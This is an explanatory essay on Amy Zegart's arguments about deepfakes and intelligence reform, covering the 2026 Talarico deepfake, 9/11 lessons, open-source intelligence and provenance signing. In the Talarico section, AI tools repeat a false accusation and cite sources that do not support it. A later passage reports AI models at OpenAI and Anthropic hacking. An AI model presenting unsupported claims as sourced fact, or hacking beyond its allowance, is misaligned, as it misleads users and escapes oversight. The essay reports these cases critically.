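Zegart and Morell's 2019 essay describes the reverse case, in which people dismiss an innocent foreign leader's true denial because the forged video looks incontrovertible. Zegart came closer to Chesney and Citron in her September 2019 article, where she foresaw people losing faith in video, but she did not make their point that a guilty person can exploit that doubt.

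The two dangers depend on opposite attitudes to video, since people must trust it to reject an innocent leader's denial and distrust it to accept a guilty leader's. Both can still happen in one country, because people may believe recordings that embarrass their opponents and doubt those that embarrass their own side. In the invented nuclear example, a guilty leader would benefit if the analysts' estimate fell from 70% to 25%. The same doubt might occasionally calm a crisis, if two governments could agree to treat a damaging but genuine video as a fake.

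### Wilde's objections

Gavin Wilde, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025) that institutions, rather than recordings, sustain public trust. On this view, people believe footage largely because a newspaper, a court or another institution they trust vouches for it. If so, better forgeries matter less than the health of those institutions. In a podcast for the national security publication Lawfare, Sherman and Wilde discussed how institutions, policy and law might address deepfakes with less focus on technology.

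The nuclear video example mostly supports Wilde's view. A competent agency would not accept the video on its own and would rely heavily on its other evidence and procedures. Zegart might agree, since she has named polarisation and lost trust among Americans as her biggest concern. But institutions also need recordings. A newspaper that can no longer rely on footage from a war zone has less evidence for its reporting and needs time to check what it has.

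Wilde's other objection concerns persuasion. *From Panic to Policy*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, draws on history and empirical research to argue that fears of foreign propaganda may be misplaced, because the relationship between what people see in the media and what they think remains unclear. This directly challenges the idea that citizens' minds are a battleground. The objection also applies to Zegart and Morell's audience figure for the 2016 campaign, which measures how many people it reached but not whether it persuaded them.

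### The Talarico video

The October 2026 video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, tests both positions. Zegart and Morell had imagined footage of a candidate committing a crime. This one instead showed a man who claimed to be a former student and made an accusation. A real recording of an actor saying the same words would have been just as false, so authenticating the video could not have shown whether the accusation was true.

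More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle.

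The man in the video claimed to be Zyon Lewis, a former student. The day after the video appeared, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real Lewis had said he was not the man in it. This favours Wilde's view, because a witness and a fact-checking organisation could rebut the video without anyone having to prove how it was made.

Yet AI tools were repeating the false claim as that correction began to appear. Almost 24 hours after the video came out, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked them whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview above Google's search results all repeated the claim. The AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter.

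Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes the errors to a "data void", the gap before reliable information about a new claim is available. She says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to target chatbots or just benefited from them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes a slower route to the same result, in which less careful outlets repeat a planted story until its Russian origin is no longer visible, and an AI tool then presents it as a neutral summary.

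These answers complicate Wilde's argument. If people trust a claim because of who stands behind it, an answer from Google or Microsoft may persuade them more than an anonymous post on X. But the tools do not always fail in this way. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard tested them in August 2026 on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots probably handle older falsehoods more easily because someone has already published a rebuttal.

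None of this shows how the video affected voters. The 850,000 figure does not show how many viewers lived in Texas, could vote or believed the accusation. NewsGuard's test shows how the AI tools answered its staff, but not how many voters asked the same thing. Talarico later beat the Republican, Ken Paxton, as CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) reported. The video did not stop him from winning, but it could still have lost him votes, or won him some from people angry about the smear. To find out, researchers would need to compare voters who saw the video with similar voters who did not.

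## What Zegart wants governments and technology companies to do

Most of Zegart's proposals concern how intelligence agencies organise, whom they hire and whom they talk to. Few involve software for spotting fakes, which has a poor record on new kinds of forgery. She focuses on organisation because her earlier research for *Spying Blind*, her book on the attacks of 11 September 2001, convinced her that agencies can see a threat coming and still fail to change.

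### What the research on 11 September found

In the decade before the September 11 attacks, a dozen commissions, think tanks and government reviews warned about terrorism and made 340 recommendations for fixing American intelligence. In the article that Nextgov republished, Zegart writes that almost none took full effect and that 268, or 79%, led to no action, "not even a phone call, memo, or meeting". The FBI named terrorism its top priority in 1998, but by the time of the attacks only 6% of its staff worked on it.

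The CIA and the FBI also had 23 chances to penetrate and possibly stop the 9/11 plot, and missed them all. Zegart (2023) recounts in *I Spy a Problem* that two of these involved Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who were on the team that crashed a plane into the Pentagon. By March 2000, after watching an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia, the CIA knew both men's names, that one had a US visa, and that the other had already entered the country. Between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to this information. Nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist for almost a year and a half, and the CIA told the FBI about them only 19 days before the attacks. The FBI gave the search its lowest priority and left it to one of its 56 field offices, which assigned it to an agent who had just finished his first year. The men had lived in San Diego under their real names and were listed in the telephone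 directory.

Zegart argues that everyone was following normal practice, rather than making individual blunders. The CIA had never routinely put suspected terrorists on a watchlist, and FBI agents made their careers through convictions. She doubts that money was the main problem, because the agencies adapted slowly both when intelligence budgets fell in the 1990s and when they grew by 49% after inflation between 2001 and 2022. She admits that outsiders can only speculate about how effective the spending is, since most budget details are secret.

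The comparison with deepfakes is strongest on how warnings are passed on. An analyst who suspects that a video is forged has to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to alert the White House or the public before the video spreads. Without such a route, a better detector would not help much, just as a better photograph of al-Mihdhar would not have put him on a watchlist.

The comparison is weaker on the evidence itself. What the CIA knew about the two hijackers was true, so the agency only had to pass it on, whereas passing on a forged video faster would make matters worse. Zegart also studied a catastrophe, which makes the warnings that came true stand out, and there is no similar count of recommendations that the agencies were right to ignore. She writes that counterterrorism money after 2001 ended up committing the agencies to fighting the last war, and an intelligence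 community rebuilt around deepfakes could make the same mistake.

### Reforms inside the agencies

Zegart and Morell want Congress to set up and oversee a commission, with help from technology companies, civil society and universities, to produce an intelligence strategy for a new technological era. They complain that the official 2019 strategy gave innovation only half a page. The commission could also decide who should authenticate a suspect video and who should warn the public, though they don't give it that task. Zegart's own research gives reason to doubt that agencies would follow a commission's advice, since many of the recommendations they ignored before 2001 came from commissions.

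Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Zegart advised, to advance AI for defence and national security generally, not to reform the intelligence agencies. In her March 2021 brief, Zegart was still asking for a commission on intelligence.

Her most persistent proposal is a separate agency for open-source intelligence. In 2019 the CIA handled this work, an arrangement that Zegart and Morell compare to keeping the air force inside the army. *Open Secrets* adds that an agency handling only unclassified material could hire engineers without making them wait months or years for security clearances, open offices in cities such as Austin and Seattle, and test commercial tools before passing the good ones to agencies that do classified work.

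Such an agency could help with forged evidence, because many forgeries would appear in public and investigators can do much of the checking with public sources. Allison Puccioni, a former army imagery analyst, led a team of Stanford students who documented atrocities in Ukraine for the United Nations. In *I Spy a Problem*, she explains that investigators can work out where and when an event happened by comparing videos with satellite images and other public information.

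An agency that specialised in open sources might also warn American officials about a fabricated story before one of them responded to it. In December 2016 a fabricated news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, tweeted in response that Israel was forgetting Pakistan was "a Nuclear state too".

But a separate agency could also make some checking harder. To judge a video about a secret nuclear programme, analysts would want to compare it with intercepted calls and spy-satellite images, which staff without clearances could not see. In 2015 the CIA's director, John Brennan, reorganised the agency partly to bring open-source officers closer to its other analysts. Zegart and Morell count this as progress, but their proposal might separate the two groups again. Unclassified findings are easy to share, as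 Zegart points out, but the new agency would still have trouble getting the secrets that might confirm or refute them.

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, expresses scepticism about the claim that secrecy no longer decides who succeeds in intelligence. Zegart does not make so strong a claim. She writes that no open source can replace a spy in a foreign leader's inner circle.

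The US government had not created the agency when Zegart repeated her call for it in 2023. In March 2024, the director of national intelligence and the CIA published *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024–2026*, which aimed instead to coordinate open-source work across existing agencies.

Zegart and Morell also want technologists to spend part of their careers in government, as "ambassadors, not just lifers", a proposal Zegart repeated in 2021 and 2023. Someone who had recently worked on a video generator might know what traces it leaves and which detectors would miss them. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, which is a good reason to prefer short stays to lifelong careers. But people who move between government and industry may have a financial interest in what the government buys or regulates. In September 2026, Zegart and Emerson Johnston warned in a report that America's advantages over China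 in scientific talent were narrowing rapidly, which would make such people harder to recruit.

### What Zegart asks of technology companies

Zegart and Morell trace the poor relations between intelligence agencies and technology companies to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. A senior executive and a former executive told one of the pair that they saw US intelligence agencies, much like Chinese operatives, as adversaries to keep out of their systems.

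Platforms and intelligence agencies each hold part of the evidence about a forgery. A platform can see which accounts posted a video first and whether they behave alike, while an agency may know that a foreign intelligence service paid for it. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force used to pass some information to platforms, according to Lawfare. The objection to such sharing is that an official who tells a company about a suspicious post may be pressuring it to remove lawful speech. Zegart and Morell say that agencies must protect privacy and civil liberties, but that principle does not settle what an official may tell a platform.

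Zegart has since called for independent testing of AI models. In November 2023 she told Stanford HAI that companies were voluntarily assessing the risks of their own models, which was "akin to having students grade their own homework". She wanted universities and others to be able to stress-test large language models before release. Her October 2026 interview with Colin Kahl also covered the subject. Morgan's summary lists it alongside that summer's hack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and what the hack suggested about concentrated corporate power.

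An opinion article in Fortune (2026) makes the same complaint, arguing that the public learned of hacking by AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose it. Both companies are now working more with outside evaluators, but in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. California has had a transparency law for the most advanced models since 2025, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how the state carries it out will affect AI governance well beyond California.

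Testing would probably help less against deepfakes than against hacking. An evaluator could check whether a commercial video generator refuses to imitate a real politician or marks its output as synthetic. But a forger can download an open-source generator and run it privately, as Shykula and colleagues did to make their podium speeches, and can remove any safeguards its developer added.

### Exposing a forgery before it appears

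Zegart counts companies and voters among intelligence agencies' new customers, and serving them requires unclassified reports. By the time *Open Secrets* appeared, agencies had begun releasing public videos about election threats and joint warnings with technical details of Chinese hacking methods.

The best example of such a warning came on 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At a State Department (2022) briefing, spokesman Ned Price announced that Russia was considering a propaganda video showing fake explosions and corpses as a pretext for invading. Brookings' *Preempting Putin* adds that the plan called for staged Ukrainian military equipment and actors playing Russian-speaking mourners. US officials cited in Alliance for Securing Democracy's *U.S. warns Russia may use fake video as pretext* said that Russian military intelligence was involved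 and had already recruited people for the staging.

In *Spy vs. Spy*, an article written soon after the invasion, Zegart offers three likely reasons for the disclosures. People find it hard to give up a lie once they believe it, so getting the truth out first helps. The disclosures would also make Vladimir Putin spend time wondering how Washington knew his plans, and would stop other governments from using Russia's story as an excuse to stay neutral or help Moscow quietly.

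Zegart also acknowledges that disclosure has risks. It may help an enemy find the person or device that supplied the information, which can endanger lives and cut off future intelligence. It can humiliate an opponent who needs a way to back down. And if a warning persuades the opponent to abandon the plan, the agencies appear to have been wrong. She still judged that the rewards far outweighed the risks, and in *Open Secrets* she calls the strategy "very effective". Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, likewise credits selected disclosures with helping to keep NATO together.

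There is less evidence for the video itself. WHYY's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* reports that Price hoped publicity would deter Russia from carrying out the staged attack. If a planned video never appears, the public cannot tell whether the warning stopped it or whether the plan was ever serious. A mistaken warning can therefore look like a success, which is the reverse of Zegart's point about successes that look like failures.

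According to Just Security, the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee repeatedly asked Price for evidence, and Price replied that his statement was the evidence. Officials had good reason to protect their source. But a government could try to discredit a genuine video of an atrocity by announcing in advance that it would be fake and refusing to explain how it knew.

The planned video relied on actors, so a better test of warning people about deepfakes came the following month, when someone released one of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky quickly denied it. The government didn't need a spy inside the operation to give that warning, because anyone could guess that Russia would want to fake a surrender. The forgery was also crude, so it is hard to tell how much the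 warning helped.

### How US policy has moved

The Foreign Malign Influence Center did much of what Zegart had asked for. Congress created it in 2022 to coordinate the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. Before the 2024 election, intelligence officials held regular briefings that included alerts about deepfake videos of Kamala Harris, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

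The federal government has since cut back this work. In December 2024 Congress let funding lapse for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to expose foreign propaganda. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to disband the Foreign Influence Task Force to free resources and "end risks of further weaponization", as NPR (2025) reported. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced her office would scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Her office had already lost more than 500 people, roughly 30% of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that opposes the cuts.

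The administration argues that these offices were political tools for censoring Americans, according to Nextgov's *Inside America's next information war* (2025). It also claims that the agencies' findings about Russia in 2016 were part of an effort to discredit Donald Trump. The censorship concern applies more to contacts with platforms than to public warnings, because voters can still watch a video and disagree when the government tells them it is fake.

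Some of the work continues. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the intelligence director's office had two officials leading the response to election threats, and that a spokesperson described its briefings as "on par with" those of earlier election years. In late September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritize defending the election, according to DiMolfetta's *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (2026).

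States and companies nevertheless said they were getting less federal help before the November midterms, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026). In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubted that the defences could keep pace. That October, independent researchers linked the Talarico video to Russia.

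Zegart and Morell's last proposal was to protect analysts' objectivity, which they put ahead of every other reform. If half the country assumes that analysts are partisan, their warning about a forgery is of little use. Zegart and Morell urged reformers not to damage that objectivity, but protecting it depends largely on presidents and their appointees. In June 2026 the acting director of national intelligence removed roughly 50 career and political staff in less than a week, according to DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026). The following month, the Brennan Center accused the director's office of neglecting foreign threats to pursue debunked theories about elections, in *To Protect Elections, Congress Must Rein in Intelligence Agency* (2026). The administration and its critics now both accuse intelligence officials of serving a party, though they mean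 different officials.

### Remedies that others stress

Zegart has written little about labelling, rules for platforms or whether the United States should make deepfakes of its own. *Open Secrets* notes that social media companies now decide what is real or fake but doesn't propose duties for them.

Many technology and media companies favour provenance records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, has a standard for them. A camera or editing program that follows the standard calculates a short code from a file's contents, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the file, the code no longer matches its contents.

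Signing footage in the camera helps honest sources more than it hinders forgers. A newspaper could show that its footage had not changed since the camera recorded it, which would make it harder for a guilty politician to call it fake. But a screenshot loses the signature, and a missing signature proves little as long as most genuine videos lack one. An informant who films a secret weapons plant may remove anything that could identify the camera, including the signature. A signature also doesn't show that the scene was real. If Russia had filmed its actors and corpses with a signing camera, the video would have passed the check.

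Laws can also require labels. Most US states that regulate deceptive AI election material require a disclosure to viewers, according to R Street, a think tank that favours limited government. A Russian group like Storm-1516 will not label its own forgeries, so duties on platforms may matter more. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and lists prominently marking deepfakes as one possible measure. Like intelligence agencies, platforms would first have to identify the deepfakes. R Street would rather rely on the public, which it credits with staying sceptical in 2024, but scepticism also adds to the liar's dividend by making it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake.

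Taiwan's government has concentrated on responding quickly. Under its "2-2-2" rule, officials are supposed to answer a false story within 20 minutes, in no more than 200 words and with two images. This suits rumours about a ministry's own policies, since the ministry already knows the truth. In the Talarico case, a reply that fast might have given chatbots something accurate to cite during the first day. The rule would work poorly for the nuclear video, because analysts could not investigate a foreign weapons programme in 20 minutes, and a mistaken denial would damage trust in later ones.

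In *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), a Brookings Institution paper, Daniel Byman and colleagues proposed that the United States and its democratic allies agree on a code of conduct for their own use of deepfakes. They also suggested a formal process in which officials would weigh the benefits of a particular deepfake against its risks, as they already do when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. A code would not restrain Russia or China, and officials might be tempted to make exceptions in a war. But a democracy caught making deepfakes would have more trouble persuading anyone that a hostile video was fake, especially if its officials, like Price in 2022, could not reveal their evidence.
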